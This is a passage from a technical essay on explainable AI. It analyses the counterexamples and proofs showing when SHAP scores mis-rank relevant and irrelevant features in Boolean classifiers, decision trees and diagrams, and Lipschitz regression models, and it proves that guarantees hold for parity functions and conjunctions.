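I5 is rarer than I2 but worse for the reader, since the feature that stands out is irrelevant. *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a full calculation for one such case. The classifier outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. This is the earlier example of I5 with the zeros and ones swapped and the features renumbered. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

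Suppose k of features 2, 3 and 4 are known to be 0. If x₁ is also known to be 0, the output is 1 when exactly one of the remaining 3 − k features is 1, which has probability (3 − k)/2³⁻ᵏ. If x₁ is unknown, the probability is half as large.

| Known zeros among features 2, 3, 4 | Expected output, x₁ unknown | Expected output, x₁ known | Contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
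| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 1 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or all three of the others. Its score is therefore the plain average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.1719. By efficiency the four scores add up to the prediction less the average output, 0 − 3/16. Features 2, 3 and 4 play identical parts, so they divide what is left equally:

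(−3/16 − 11/64) / 3 = −23/192 ≈ −0.1198.

The relevant features score low because their contributions partly cancel. Revealing that x₂ is 0 raises the expected output from 3/16 to 1/4 if done first, but lowers it from 1/2 to 0 if done last. Feature 1's contributions are never negative, so they don't cancel.

A signed ranking would put feature 1 last, as it did in the earlier version of this example, and would put collateral last in the lending example. The 7,632 functions with I7 that Marques-Silva and Huang cite against this defence do not quite refute it, because the counts do not separate cases where both features push towards the prediction from cases where both push away from it. When both push away, the signed ranking correctly puts the irrelevant feature lower.

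Still, a signed ranking can fail even with two classes and uniform inputs. Let A be the earlier three-feature classifier, which outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0, and consider A AND (x₄ OR x₅) at (1,0,0,0,1), where the output is 0. Since x₅ is 1, fixing features at their present values can never force the bracket to be false, so only A can guarantee the prediction. The abductive explanations are {1,2} and {2,3}, which makes feature 1 relevant and feature 4 irrelevant. Feature 1's contributions cancel exactly, because features 2 and 3 have the same value and play symmetric roles. Feature 4 gets a negative score, because fixing x₄ at 0 makes the bracket less likely to be true. Both the signed and the absolute ranking therefore place the irrelevant feature 4, which pushes towards the prediction, above the relevant feature 1, which scores zero.

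### Classifiers with more features

Every failure among the four-feature functions recurs with any larger number of features, because adding a feature that the classifier ignores changes neither the scores of the other features nor their relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva prove a more interesting result, with constructions in which the classifier depends on the added features. Most of these constructions start from an almost arbitrary function.

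Their construction for I1 is the simplest. It starts with two different functions κ₁ and κ₂ of the same m features, where κ₂ outputs 1 wherever κ₁ does. It then adds one feature, n, to form a new classifier that outputs κ₁ when xₙ = 0 and κ₂ when xₙ = 1. The instance is a point where both functions output 0, with xₙ = 1, so the prediction is 0. The proof that feature n is irrelevant but has a non-zero score goes as follows.

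1. Suppose a set of features that includes n forces the prediction. Then κ₂ outputs 0 at every point that agrees with the instance on the rest of the set.
2. κ₁ must output 0 at all those points too, since κ₂ outputs 1 wherever κ₁ does.
3. The rest of the set therefore forces the prediction without n. No minimal set contains n, so n is irrelevant.
4. Now let S be any set of the original features. With xₙ unknown, the expected output is halfway between the averages of κ₁ and κ₂ over the points that agree with the instance on S. Learning that xₙ = 1 moves it to the average of κ₂. The contribution of n is half the difference between the two averages.
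5. This difference is never negative, and it is positive when S is empty, because κ₂ outputs 1 at more points than κ₁. The score of n is therefore positive.

With κ₁ = x₁ AND x₂ and κ₂ = x₁, the construction gives a three-feature classifier whose scores at (0,0,1) are −0.417, −0.042 and +0.083 for features 1, 2 and 3. Only feature 1 is relevant, and its score is still the largest in magnitude, so the features are ranked correctly. The AND of two inputs has the same form, with κ₂ = x₁ and a κ₁ that always outputs 0, but Huang and Marques-Silva require κ₁ to be non-constant, so their construction starts at three features.

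By the same argument, the strict guarantee fails for every two-class classifier that has independent yes/no features, uses at least two of them, and responds to one of them in only one direction. Suppose that changing feature n from 0 to 1 sometimes raises the output and never lowers it, as having a guarantor never hurts an applicant. Setting xₙ to 0 and then to 1 gives two functions of the other features that fit the construction. If the second function outputs 0 anywhere, I1 occurs at that point with xₙ = 1. If the second outputs 1 everywhere and the first outputs 1 somewhere, the same proof with zeros and ones exchanged gives I1 there, with xₙ = 0. Otherwise, the classifier just copies xₙ, so it uses only one feature.

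This explains why only 214 functions avoid I1. Eight of them copy or negate a single feature. In the other 206, each feature that affects the output must raise it at some inputs and lower it at others.

For I3, Huang and Marques-Silva use two copies of the same function, each with its own features, and another feature that selects which copy to output. At the instance, both copies have the same values and output 1. The selector is relevant, because an explanation of the chosen copy guarantees the prediction only if the selector is also fixed. But its score is zero, because each set of known features has a counterpart with the two copies exchanged, and the selector's contributions to the two sets are equal and opposite. The smallest case, with one feature per copy, is the three-feature classifier A again. The contributions cancel only if the two copies have matching input probabilities, so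 this failure is as fragile as the earlier example of I3.

The construction for I4 adds one more feature to this arrangement. When the extra feature is 0, the classifier outputs the AND of the two copies. When it is 1, the selector chooses between them as before. The AND of the copies can be 1 only when the chosen copy is 1, so the proof for I1 applies to the extra feature at a point where both copies output 0. At that point, the extra feature is irrelevant but gets a positive score, while the selector is relevant but still scores zero. In the smallest case, with four features, the extra feature scores 0.083.

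The construction for I5 generalises the example with three relevant features. The classifier outputs 1 when one added feature has its present value and exactly one of m others differs from its own. Huang and Marques-Silva derive the score of the irrelevant added feature,

Sv(n) = [1/(m + 1)] × [1 − (m + 2)/2ᵐ⁺¹],

which gives 11/64 for m = 3, as it should. The total again fixes the other scores. Each relevant feature gets −[Sv(n)/m + 1/2ᵐ⁺¹], so the gap widens as the classifier grows. With ten relevant features, the irrelevant one scores about 0.090 and each relevant one about −0.0095. Someone reading those scores would see a single important feature, and it would be the only one that did not matter. The classifier is an odd one, since it outputs 1 at only ten of its 2,048 inputs.

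The constructions for I2 and I7 are more elaborate, and the one for I7 needs at least seven features. In the I7 construction, the prediction is 0 and the irrelevant feature has a larger positive score than a relevant one. Both scores count against the prediction, so a signed ranking would order the two features correctly. This makes the construction weaker evidence against signed rankings than it appears.

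None of these proofs shows that failures are common in large classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva derive lower bounds on the number of functions with each issue, but they describe the bounds as fairly loose. For I2 with four features, the bound is one function, although the true number is 40,448. For I3 with five features, the bound is 14 functions out of more than four billion. They leave the actual distribution to further research.

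### A tree whose deciding feature scores zero

I8 does not occur in any of the four-feature functions, but it does occur in a small decision tree with more than two classes. The tree comes from *Explainability is Not a Game*, where Marques-Silva and Huang again use the example of an imaginary college that forecasts its students' extra-curricular activities. Feature 1 is 1 for honours students, feature 2 is 1 for students from urban households, and feature 3 is 0 for humanities, 1 for arts and 2 for sciences. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four activities if they study arts and come from non-urban households, seven if they study arts and come from urban households, and none if they study humanities or sciences.

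The instance (1,1,2) is an honours student from an urban household who studies science, and its prediction is 1. The classifier predicts 1 for all honours students and no one else, so the feature set {1} is the only abductive explanation, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

Once feature 1 is known, the expected output is 1 whatever else is known. Without it, the expected outputs are:

- 17/12 if nothing is known;
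- 5/3 if only the urban household is known;
- 1/2 if only the field of study is known;
- 1/2 if both are known.

Learning feature 1 therefore changes the expected output by −5/12, −2/3, +1/2 and +1/2 in these four situations. The formula for three players gives the first and last a weight of 1/3 and the middle two a weight of 1/6:

Sv(1) = −5/36 − 1/9 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 0.

The urban household scores 1/12 (about 0.083), and the field of study scores −0.5. Every feature has the wrong kind of score. Ranking the features by signed score does not help, because it puts the urban household first.

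Marques-Silva and Huang then give a second tree, which predicts two and three activities instead of four and seven for non-honours students of arts. The predictions for honours students and the explanations of this instance stay the same. But the new predictions for students of arts change the order of importance for this student of science. The scores become 0.278 for feature 1, 0.028 for feature 2 and −0.222 for feature 3, so the deciding feature now comes first.

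Their general formula makes the reason clear. Let α be the number of the predicted class and σ₁ to σ₆ the numbers of the classes that the tree gives to the six kinds of non-honours student, listed by household and then by field. Then

Sv(1) = α/2 − (2σ₁ + 2σ₂ + 5σ₃ + 4σ₄ + 4σ₅ + 19σ₆)/72.

The six weights in the bracket add up to 36, so the deciding feature's score is half the gap between the predicted class's number and a weighted average of the others. In the first tree that average is (2 × 4 + 4 × 7)/36 = 1, which equals the predicted class's number, so the score is zero. For almost any choice of the other six numbers, some value of α gives feature 1 a score of zero, although α may not be a whole number.

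The problem disappears if each tree's output is replaced by 1 when the class is 1 and by 0 otherwise. Both trees then compute the same function, x₁. The scores are 0.5 for feature 1 and zero for the other two, as the strict guarantee requires, and the same features are relevant as before. The fault in this example therefore comes from averaging class numbers, and explaining whether the classifier predicts the class in question avoids it.

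The same remedy does nothing for the Boolean failures, since a Boolean function already has only two outputs.

Two-class classifiers are safer than this tree in one respect, because a feature that forces their prediction on its own can never score zero. If the prediction is 0, learning that feature's value brings the expected output down to 0 or leaves it there. The feature's contributions are therefore never positive, and the one it makes when nothing else is known is negative, so its score is negative. The signs are reversed for a prediction of 1.

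If the features are also independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, no irrelevant feature can outrank the deciding one. An irrelevant feature adds nothing once the deciding feature is known. Before that, learning its value can at most double the expected output or reduce it to 0. Either way, the expected output changes by no more than its current value, which is the amount that learning the deciding feature would remove. The deciding feature also contributes to sets that include the irrelevant one, which puts it strictly ahead. So every relevant feature in the census that ranks below an irrelevant one can force the prediction only together with other features. That is true of income and savings in the lending example, and of the three relevant features in the example of I5.

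### Trees and diagrams that other people built

Some of the evidence comes from models that Huang and Marques-Silva did not design as counterexamples. In their first paper, they trained decision trees on six public benchmark datasets with between six and ten yes/no features. The trees test each feature at most once on any path from the root to a leaf. I2 occurred in all six, at between 3.1% and 59.4% of the possible inputs, and in three of them at more than half. Across all six, it occurred at 995 of 3,200 inputs. I3 and I4 did not occur. At one input with nine features, two irrelevant features ranked second and third, ahead of six relevant ones.

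Later, Huang and Marques-Silva tested two trees adapted from other people's publications. One, from a 2020 paper by Viviane Lelis and colleagues, helps diagnose meningitis from nine features such as age, vomiting and petechiae (small red spots on the skin). The other, from Zhi-Hua Zhou's 2021 textbook on machine learning, classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 151 of 768 instances (19.7%) in the meningitis tree and at 82 of 486 instances (about 17%) in the fruit tree.

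One of the meningitis cases is a patient over five years old from a rural area, with a headache and in a coma, but without petechiae, neck stiffness, vomiting or seizures. The tree predicts class 1, and this prediction has two abductive explanations, age with the absence of vomiting and age with area. Age scores 0.357, while area and the absence of vomiting score 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae scores −0.143, so it ranks second by absolute value although it is irrelevant. A doctor who followed this ranking would give it more weight than area and the absence of vomiting, which do help to force the prediction. The signed ranking would correct the mistake in this case, because the absence of petechiae pushes the prediction away from class 1.

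At two other instances of the same tree, the patient's area is relevant but scores zero, while coma and gender are irrelevant but have non-zero scores. I4 therefore occurs in a published model. It matters less in practice than the misplaced petechiae, because the scores for coma and gender are at most 0.0004 in absolute value and the area appears in only one explanation, which has four features. In both instances, petechiae alone force the prediction and have the highest score.

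The percentages for the two trees cover every possible combination of feature values, since 768 and 486 are the sizes of the two feature spaces. Each combination counts once, however rare it is among real patients or fruit, so the share of real patients with a misleading ranking could be higher or lower than 19.7%.

Huang and Marques-Silva's test of decision diagrams is closer to real cases in this respect. A decision diagram resembles a decision tree, but different branches can lead to the same node, and in the ordered kind used here every path tests the features in the same order. They built five diagrams of 68 to 248 nodes from public datasets and tested 200 instances of each, or all of them if there were fewer. I2 occurred at 11.5% to 33.3% of a diagram's instances. The highest rate was 22 of 66 instances, for a diagram about patients recovering from surgery. The other three diagrams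 had rates of 24.5%, 32% and 32%.

These scores still assume uniform inputs, even though the instances come from datasets. The same diagrams could give different scores, and perhaps different rankings, under the distribution of the data. One of the five datasets, about cars, has four classes, so its result may partly reflect how the classes were numbered. The other four datasets and the two trees have two classes each, so numbering doesn't explain their results. Together with the trained trees, this is good evidence that I2 is common in small models that people might actually use, at least with uniform inputs. We learn little from it about how often I2 occurs in models with hundreds of features, for which exact scores are usually infeasible to compute.

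### What a counterexample rules out

A single failure refutes a guarantee for a whole family, so decision trees as a family have neither the strict nor the ranking guarantee. Even the family of trees with at most six tests and no feature repeated on any path fails the ranking guarantee, because the lending rule can be written as a six-test tree of this kind.

A failure in one tree does not mean that every tree fails. A decision tree can represent any function of four yes/no features by testing all four in turn, so decision trees include all 40,448 functions that have I2 and all 25,086 that do not. The same is true of decision diagrams. An owner who knows only that a model is a tree therefore cannot tell which group it belongs to. A safe family would have to restrict what the tree computes, because a function has the same scores and explanations however it is written.

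By the extended argument about I1, every two-class classifier with independent yes/no features fails the strict guarantee if it uses two or more features and responds to one of them in only one direction. There is no comparable result here for the ranking guarantee, so the owner of a particular tree would have to check whether that tree meets it.

This check is feasible for one instance of a decision tree, because there are fast exact algorithms for computing the scores and finding the relevant features. Checking every instance is harder, because each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of instances. Checking even one instance also requires finding its relevant features, so the scores are no longer needed to identify them. A proof for a whole family of classifiers would be more useful, because people could then trust the ranking without first working out which features are relevant.

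## Do regression models and smooth models escape?

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a probability, instead of a class. Its SHAP scores might be safer for two reasons. The deciding feature in the honours-student tree scored zero because the formula averaged arbitrary class numbers, whereas averaging prices makes sense because a price is a real quantity. The output of many regression models also changes gradually as the inputs change, while a classifier jumps from one class to another. Gradual change limits how far inputs that differ from the instance can pull the expected output, which might keep the scores of irrelevant features small.

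The usual way to make "gradually" precise is Lipschitz continuity. A model f is Lipschitz-continuous if there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

The smallest such L is the model's Lipschitz constant, roughly its steepest slope. Researchers who want models to resist adversarial examples try to keep it low, because it limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that neither real-valued outputs nor a Lipschitz constant prevents misleading scores.

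### The similarity test

With real outputs, relevance depends on a tolerance δ, as in the points-system example, since nobody cares if a predicted house price moves by a penny. Létoffé and colleagues express this as a similarity test, in which an input x is similar to the instance v if

|f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ.

A set of features is now sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on those features is similar to it. For classifiers, two inputs are similar if they are assigned the same class. The definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations, relevance and irrelevance carry over unchanged, as does the duality between the two kinds of explanation.

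*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) had already used such a tolerance to explain neural networks, but it let the free features move only a small distance from their current values. Létoffé and colleagues let the free features take any value in their range, the same range that the SHAP score averages over.

### A table with four outputs

The simplest counterexample has two yes/no features and a number a, which can be anything except zero.

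| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6a |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2a |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it. If δ is small, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. With uniform inputs, the worths are v(∅) = 1 − a, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 + a and v({1,2}) = 1, so

Sv(1) = ½ [1 − (1 − a)] + ½ [1 − (1 + a)] = 0,

Sv(2) = ½ [(1 + a) − (1 − a)] + ½ [1 − 1] = a.

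The deciding feature scores zero, while the irrelevant one, feature 2, always scores an eighth of the gap between the highest and lowest outputs. That gap is 8|a|, so increasing |a| can make feature 2's score arbitrarily large, but not relative to the gap. The order of the features is equally wrong for every a.

Adding a constant to every output does not change the scores, so the same failure can occur in a model that predicts probabilities. For example, if the outputs in the four rows are 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, feature 1 has a score of zero and feature 2 has a score of 0.05.

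The wrong order, unlike the exact zero, does not require a careful choice of numbers. Suppose the first two outputs are 1 + b and 1 + c instead. The scores are then −(b + 3c)/8 and (c − b)/8. The irrelevant feature outranks the deciding one whenever b and c have opposite signs and b has the larger absolute value, that is, when changing feature 1 alone moves the output one way and changing both features moves it further the other way.

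Two-class classifiers are safe from this because their prediction is always the lowest or highest possible output. Models with real-valued outputs lack that protection because their predictions can lie between those extremes.

### Models with real-valued inputs

A table with three distinct outputs may still look artificial, so Létoffé and colleagues turn to a model with two inputs between −½ and 3/2. Its output is

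- x₁ if x₁ ≥ ½;
- x₂ − 2 if both inputs are below ½;
- x₂ + 1 if x₁ < ½ and x₂ ≥ ½.

We can replace each row of the table with a region whose average output equals that row's value. For a = ½, the average is 1 where x₁ ≥ ½, −2 where both inputs are below ½, and 2 where only x₁ is below ½. At (1,1), holding x₁ at 1 again fixes the output at 1, yet feature 1 scores zero and feature 2 scores ½.

This model is discontinuous. When x₁ is below ½, for example, the output jumps by 3 as x₂ passes ½. The next model removes the jumps. Its inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the formula that Létoffé and colleagues give is easier to follow when rewritten as

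f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × s,

where, for positive a, the slope s depends on the region:

| | x₁ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 + 4a |
| x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 + 28a(x₂ − 1) | 1 + 4a(2 − x₂) |

(For negative a, the two columns swap and |a| replaces a.) When x₁ = 1, the slope has no effect, so the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. When x₁ is unknown, the expected output depends on which side of 1 is steeper. At x₂ = 1, the upper side is steeper, and the average output is 1 + a. Averaged over all values of x₂, the slope is 1 + 7a on the lower side and 1 + 3a on the upper side, so the average output is 1 − a. These worths match the table's, so the scores are again 0 and a.

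The model is Lipschitz-continuous because each of its four pieces has bounded slope on this square and neighbouring pieces agree along their shared edges. The steepest slope in any piece is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole model.

The model still has kinks along the lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where it is not differentiable. Létoffé and colleagues sketch a way to smooth them. In a thin strip around x₁ = 1, they replace the model with polynomials in x₁ that match its values in the middle and at the edges of the strip, and its first n derivatives at the edges. Infinitely many polynomials meet these conditions, so one can pick some that also preserve the average output. Treating x₂ = 1 similarly makes the model n times differentiable, for any chosen n, without changing its scores.

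A single polynomial makes the point more directly. On the same square, take

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 3a(x₁ − 1)² [1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²].

When x₁ = 1, the output is again 1 whatever the value of x₂. With uniform inputs, (x₁ − 1)² and (x₂ − 1)² each average 1/3, so the expected output is 1 + a when only x₂ = 1 is known and 1 + a(1 − 2) = 1 − a when nothing is known. The scores are again 0 for x₁ and a for x₂, even though this model is infinitely differentiable and Lipschitz-continuous on the square. So neither continuity nor differentiability is enough to secure the strict guarantee or the ranking guarantee.

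### The tolerance and the input distribution

The choice of δ affects which guarantee fails. In the four-row table there are three cases.

- If δ is below 2|a|, only feature 1 is relevant, and both guarantees fail.
- If δ is at least 2|a| but below 6|a|, either feature alone is sufficient, so both are relevant. The ranking guarantee holds because there is no irrelevant feature, but feature 1's zero still breaks the strict guarantee.
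- If δ is 6|a| or more, every input is similar to the instance and neither feature is relevant. Feature 2's non-zero score then breaks the strict guarantee.

So the strict guarantee fails at every tolerance. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* uses the same table with a = ¼ and δ = 0.5. Because this δ is exactly 2|a|, the paper's test, applied literally, makes both features relevant. With any smaller tolerance, feature 2 is irrelevant, as the paper reports. The models with real-valued inputs allow larger tolerances. Feature 2 is irrelevant for any δ below 1 in the discontinuous model and below 1 + 4|a| in the Lipschitz family.

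All these scores assume uniform, independent inputs. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ in the table are independent and equal 1 with probabilities p and q. The scores become

Sv(1) = 2a(1 − p)(1 − 2q) and Sv(2) = 4a(1 − p)(1 − q).

Feature 1's score is zero only when q is exactly ½. But the irrelevant feature outranks it whenever q is below ¾, for any p below 1, so the wrong order depends much less on the exact value of q than the zero score does.

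Changing the distribution can stop one model's scores from misleading, but it doesn't work for regression models in general. For any distribution in which the inputs are independent and each sometimes differs from 1, replacing the 6 in the polynomial with 2 divided by the average of (x₂ − 1)² makes feature 1's score zero again and keeps feature 2's score non-zero.

Averaging only over inputs near the instance doesn't help in general either. If the inputs to the Lipschitz family stay within r of 1, the scores become −ra(1 − r) and r²a, so the order is correct for r below ½. But shrinking the whole model, inputs and outputs alike, to fit the smaller square brings the failure back without making the slopes any steeper.

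These failures can also extend to nearby inputs, which matters because a real input would almost never hit one exact point. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that if a model with d features has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by some distance changes its list of Shapley values by at most 2√d × L times that distance. This result covers SHAP scores when the inputs are independent. In the Lipschitz family, the scores near (1,1) are therefore close to 0 and a. If δ is above zero but below 1 + 4|a|, feature 1 also remains the only relevant feature near that point, so the order is wrong throughout a small region around (1,1).

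*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for models that are smooth across most, but not necessarily all, pairs of nearby inputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that a general bound of this kind is sometimes exact, so no tighter bound holds for every model. All three papers are about whether similar inputs get similar explanations. A stable explanation can still be wrong, and nearby inputs then get similarly wrong explanations.

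Létoffé and colleagues deliberately built models that make this mistake, so their examples don't show how often trained regression models make it. They give no count like the one for four-feature Boolean functions.

### Can the Lipschitz constant limit the error?

The Lipschitz constant helps show whether a less steep model has smaller errors. Létoffé and colleagues don't calculate it for their family, remarking that it "does not provide relevant insights". If distance is the sum of the changes in the two features, the constant is 1 + 28|a|. The irrelevant feature's score is a, so its size can grow only if the model gets steeper, and it is always less than 1/28 of the constant. The family therefore doesn't rule out a bound on the size of the error that depends on the Lipschitz constant.

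Let dᵢ be the average distance between feature i's possible values and its current value. If the inputs are independent, learning feature i changes the expected output by at most L × dᵢ, whichever other features are already known. Feature i's Shapley value is an average of such changes, so its absolute value is also at most L × dᵢ.

This ceiling applies to every feature, but irrelevant features have a lower one. When δ = 0 and an abductive explanation has k features, an irrelevant feature adds nothing once those k features are known. In a random order it comes after all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), so its score is at most k/(k + 1) of the ceiling. If the model has m features, k is at most m − 1, so any feature that scores above (m − 1)/m of its ceiling must be relevant. With ten features, that threshold is 90% of the ceiling, which few features are likely to exceed.

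No limit on the constant can guarantee the correct order of the features, though. Multiplying the outputs and δ by the same small number makes the model as flat as one likes, but it shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves the same features relevant. If δ stays fixed while the outputs shrink, the wrong order at (1,1) eventually disappears, but by then changing either feature alone never moves the output by more than δ, so the similarity test no longer distinguishes the two features.

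The strength of the interaction between features is a more promising quantity. An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score only if it affects the output at some values of the other features but not at their present ones. The mixed second derivative measures this dependence, because it is the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as another changes. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) uses it to approximately bound how much one feature's score changes when another feature is removed from the game.

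The same idea bounds the error when there are two features and feature 1 alone fixes the output exactly. If the mixed derivative never exceeds M in size, then at any value of x₁ the effect of feature 2 is at most M × d₁ × d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two features' distances from their present values. Feature 2 contributes only in the half of the orders where it comes first, so its score is at most M × d₁ × d₂ / 2. This bound is zero for additive models, in which features do not interact.

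When a model's features interact, even a very small M does not guarantee the right order, because the relevant feature's score may be smaller still. In the Lipschitz family, M shrinks along with a, but the irrelevant feature ranks first for every nonzero a.

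## For which simple classifiers can a guarantee be proved?

The failures so far come from how features combine, so a guarantee seems most likely for classifiers that combine them in very simple ways. No published work appears to prove the strict or the ranking guarantee for any such family of classifiers. The results below are therefore derived from the definitions, with citations where published work supplies a step or proves something similar. They apply to classifiers with two classes and independent yes/no features, where each feature has a nonzero probability of being 0 and of being 1.

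### Parity functions

A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. With two inputs it is the "exactly one of two" classifier from earlier. Suppose that a parity function uses m inputs and that the inputs are uniform. As long as one of the m is unknown, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 1/2. Only the last input to become known changes it, from 1/2 to the prediction. Each input is last in 1/m of the orders, so each one scores

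+1/(2m) if the prediction is 1, and −1/(2m) if it is 0.

At every instance, changing any one of the m inputs changes the output, so only the full set forces the prediction and all m inputs are also relevant. Features that the function ignores are irrelevant and score zero. Parity functions and their negations therefore meet the strict guarantee.

They do so for other input probabilities too. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) show in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* that a feature's score is a polynomial in the input probabilities that is linear in each one separately. The score of feature i is therefore a weighted average, with positive weights, of its values in the extreme cases where each other feature is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, so it is enough to check these cases.

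1. In one extreme case, let r be the number of other features that are certain to differ from their present values as long as they are unknown. Let q be the chance that feature i differs from its own present value.
2. Suppose k of those r features are still unknown when feature i becomes known. If k is even, their effects on the parity cancel, and learning feature i moves the expected output towards the prediction by q. If k is odd, it moves the expected output away by q.
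3. In a random order, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to r. Since the count starts at 0, even values are at least as common as odd ones, so the average movement is never away from the prediction.
4. When r is 0, the movement is always towards the prediction. This case has a positive weight, so the score of feature i is never zero.

Every input that a parity function uses therefore pushes towards the predicted class, whatever the probabilities, so a signed ranking also puts the relevant features first.

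So classifiers with the strict guarantee exist, but parity functions are of little use as models. Under uniform inputs, their scores show only which features the function uses, and these features are the same at every instance. A model trained on parity data does not necessarily have the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six benchmarks, one of which labels each case by the parity of five of its ten features. The tree for that benchmark used all ten, so it had not learned the exact function, and an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 32.3% of the inputs.

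### What the two-input AND rules out

The AND of two inputs fails the strict guarantee at (0,1) for all input probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, as the opening example showed. Any family that contains it fails too. That excludes most of the classifiers people use:

- decision trees, which can test x₁ and then, if it is 1, test x₂;
- random forests and boosted trees, which can consist of a single tree;
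- rule lists and rule sets, which can contain the one rule "if x₁ and x₂, then 1";
- linear threshold models, including the class labels of logistic regression, which can output 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5;
- naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from each feature and can require evidence from both;
- neural networks, which can contain a single threshold unit;
- monotone classifiers, in which raising an input never lowers the output.

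Ten functions of two yes/no inputs depend on both inputs. Eight of them are AND itself or AND with 0 and 1 swapped in any of the inputs or the output, and these swaps do not affect whether the strict guarantee holds. The other two are parity and its negation.

Many families of classifiers are closed under fixing inputs. For example, setting a feature of a decision tree to a constant leaves a smaller decision tree. The strict guarantee holds for such a family only if every member is a parity function or the negation of one. To see why, note that every yes/no classifier can be written in exactly one way as the parity of a list of ANDs, where an AND may have just one input and the whole may be negated. If the classifier is neither a parity function nor the negation of one, some AND in the list has two or more inputs. Take a shortest such AND and choose two of its inputs. Fix its other inputs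 at 1 and all inputs outside it at 0. Every other AND with two or more inputs becomes 0, because it includes at least one input from outside. This leaves a two-input AND, possibly with inputs or the output negated. The family contains this function, which violates the guarantee, so the family fails.

Families that are not closed under fixing inputs are less restricted, but knock-out rules still rule out a guarantee for many of them. Suppose a lender rejects everyone under 18 and judges the rest on other features. Being 18 or over can only help an applicant, so the strict guarantee fails by the earlier argument about features that work in one direction.

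### Conjunctions and disjunctions

A conjunction is an AND of any number of inputs. It cannot meet the strict guarantee if it has more than one input, but it meets the ranking guarantee under uniform inputs.

If all m inputs of the conjunction are 1, the prediction is 1, and every input is relevant and has the same positive score. Otherwise the prediction is 0. Any single input at 0 forces that prediction, so each input at 0 is an abductive explanation by itself, and the inputs at 1 are irrelevant.

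Suppose that n inputs are at 1. If s inputs are known and all of them are 1, the expected output is 2^(s−m), the chance that the other m − s are also 1. Learning an input at 0 brings it down to 0. Learning another input at 1 doubles it, which is an increase of the same amount, 2^(s−m). Once a 0 is known, nothing changes the expected output any more. With w(s) = s!(m − s − 1)!/m! for the Shapley weight, the absolute scores are

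relevant feature: Σ C(n, s) w(s) 2^(s−m), for s from 0 to n;

irrelevant feature: Σ C(n−1, s) w(s) 2^(s−m), for s from 0 to n − 1.

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the n inputs that equal 1. For an irrelevant feature, only n − 1 are available, because the feature itself is one of the n. Each term in the second sum is at most as large as the matching term in the first, and the first sum has one more positive term. The relevant feature therefore always has the larger absolute score.

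With three inputs, for example, the scores at (0,0,1) are −1/12 for each of the two relevant features and +1/24 for the irrelevant one. At (0,1,1) they are −7/24 for the relevant feature and +1/12 for each irrelevant one.

Disjunctions, which output 1 when at least one input is 1, meet the ranking guarantee by symmetry with conjunctions. Swapping 0 and 1 in all the inputs and in the output turns a disjunction into a conjunction. This swap reverses the signs of the scores but doesn't change their sizes or which features are relevant.

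The same proof can apply when the original features aren't yes/no. For example, the rule "over 60, and income below 20,000" is a conjunction of two conditions on different features. The proof applies with these conditions as inputs if the features are independent and each condition holds half the time. Someone who can read such a rule can see which conditions fail and doesn't need the scores, so the guarantee would matter more to someone who receives the scores without the rule.

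### When some inputs are rarer than others

Real conditions seldom hold exactly half the time, and the ranking guarantee for conjunctions depends on how often they do. Take the three-input AND at (0,0,1), and let the inputs equal 1 with probabilities p, q and r. The scores are

Sv(1) = Sv(2) = −pq(2r + 1)/6,

Sv(3) = pq(1 − r)/3.

The irrelevant third feature has the largest absolute score whenever 2(1 − r) > 2r + 1, or equivalently r < 1/4. The other two probabilities do not affect the order.

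An alarm that sounds only when three faults occur together illustrates this. Suppose that each fault independently has a 10% chance of being present, and that only the third is present now. The alarm is silent because the first two are absent. Yet the first two faults each have a Shapley value of −0.002, while the third has +0.003. The third ranks first because learning that it is present makes the alarm ten times as likely when the state of the other two is unknown.

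The threshold rises for longer conjunctions. With z inputs at 0 and a single input at 1, the irrelevant input outranks the others if its chance of being 1 is below

½ (1 − 1/z).

This is 1/4 for z = 2 and 0.45 for z = 10, and it approaches 1/2 as z grows. So if every input has the same chance of being 1, and that chance is below one half, the ranking fails for every conjunction that is long enough.

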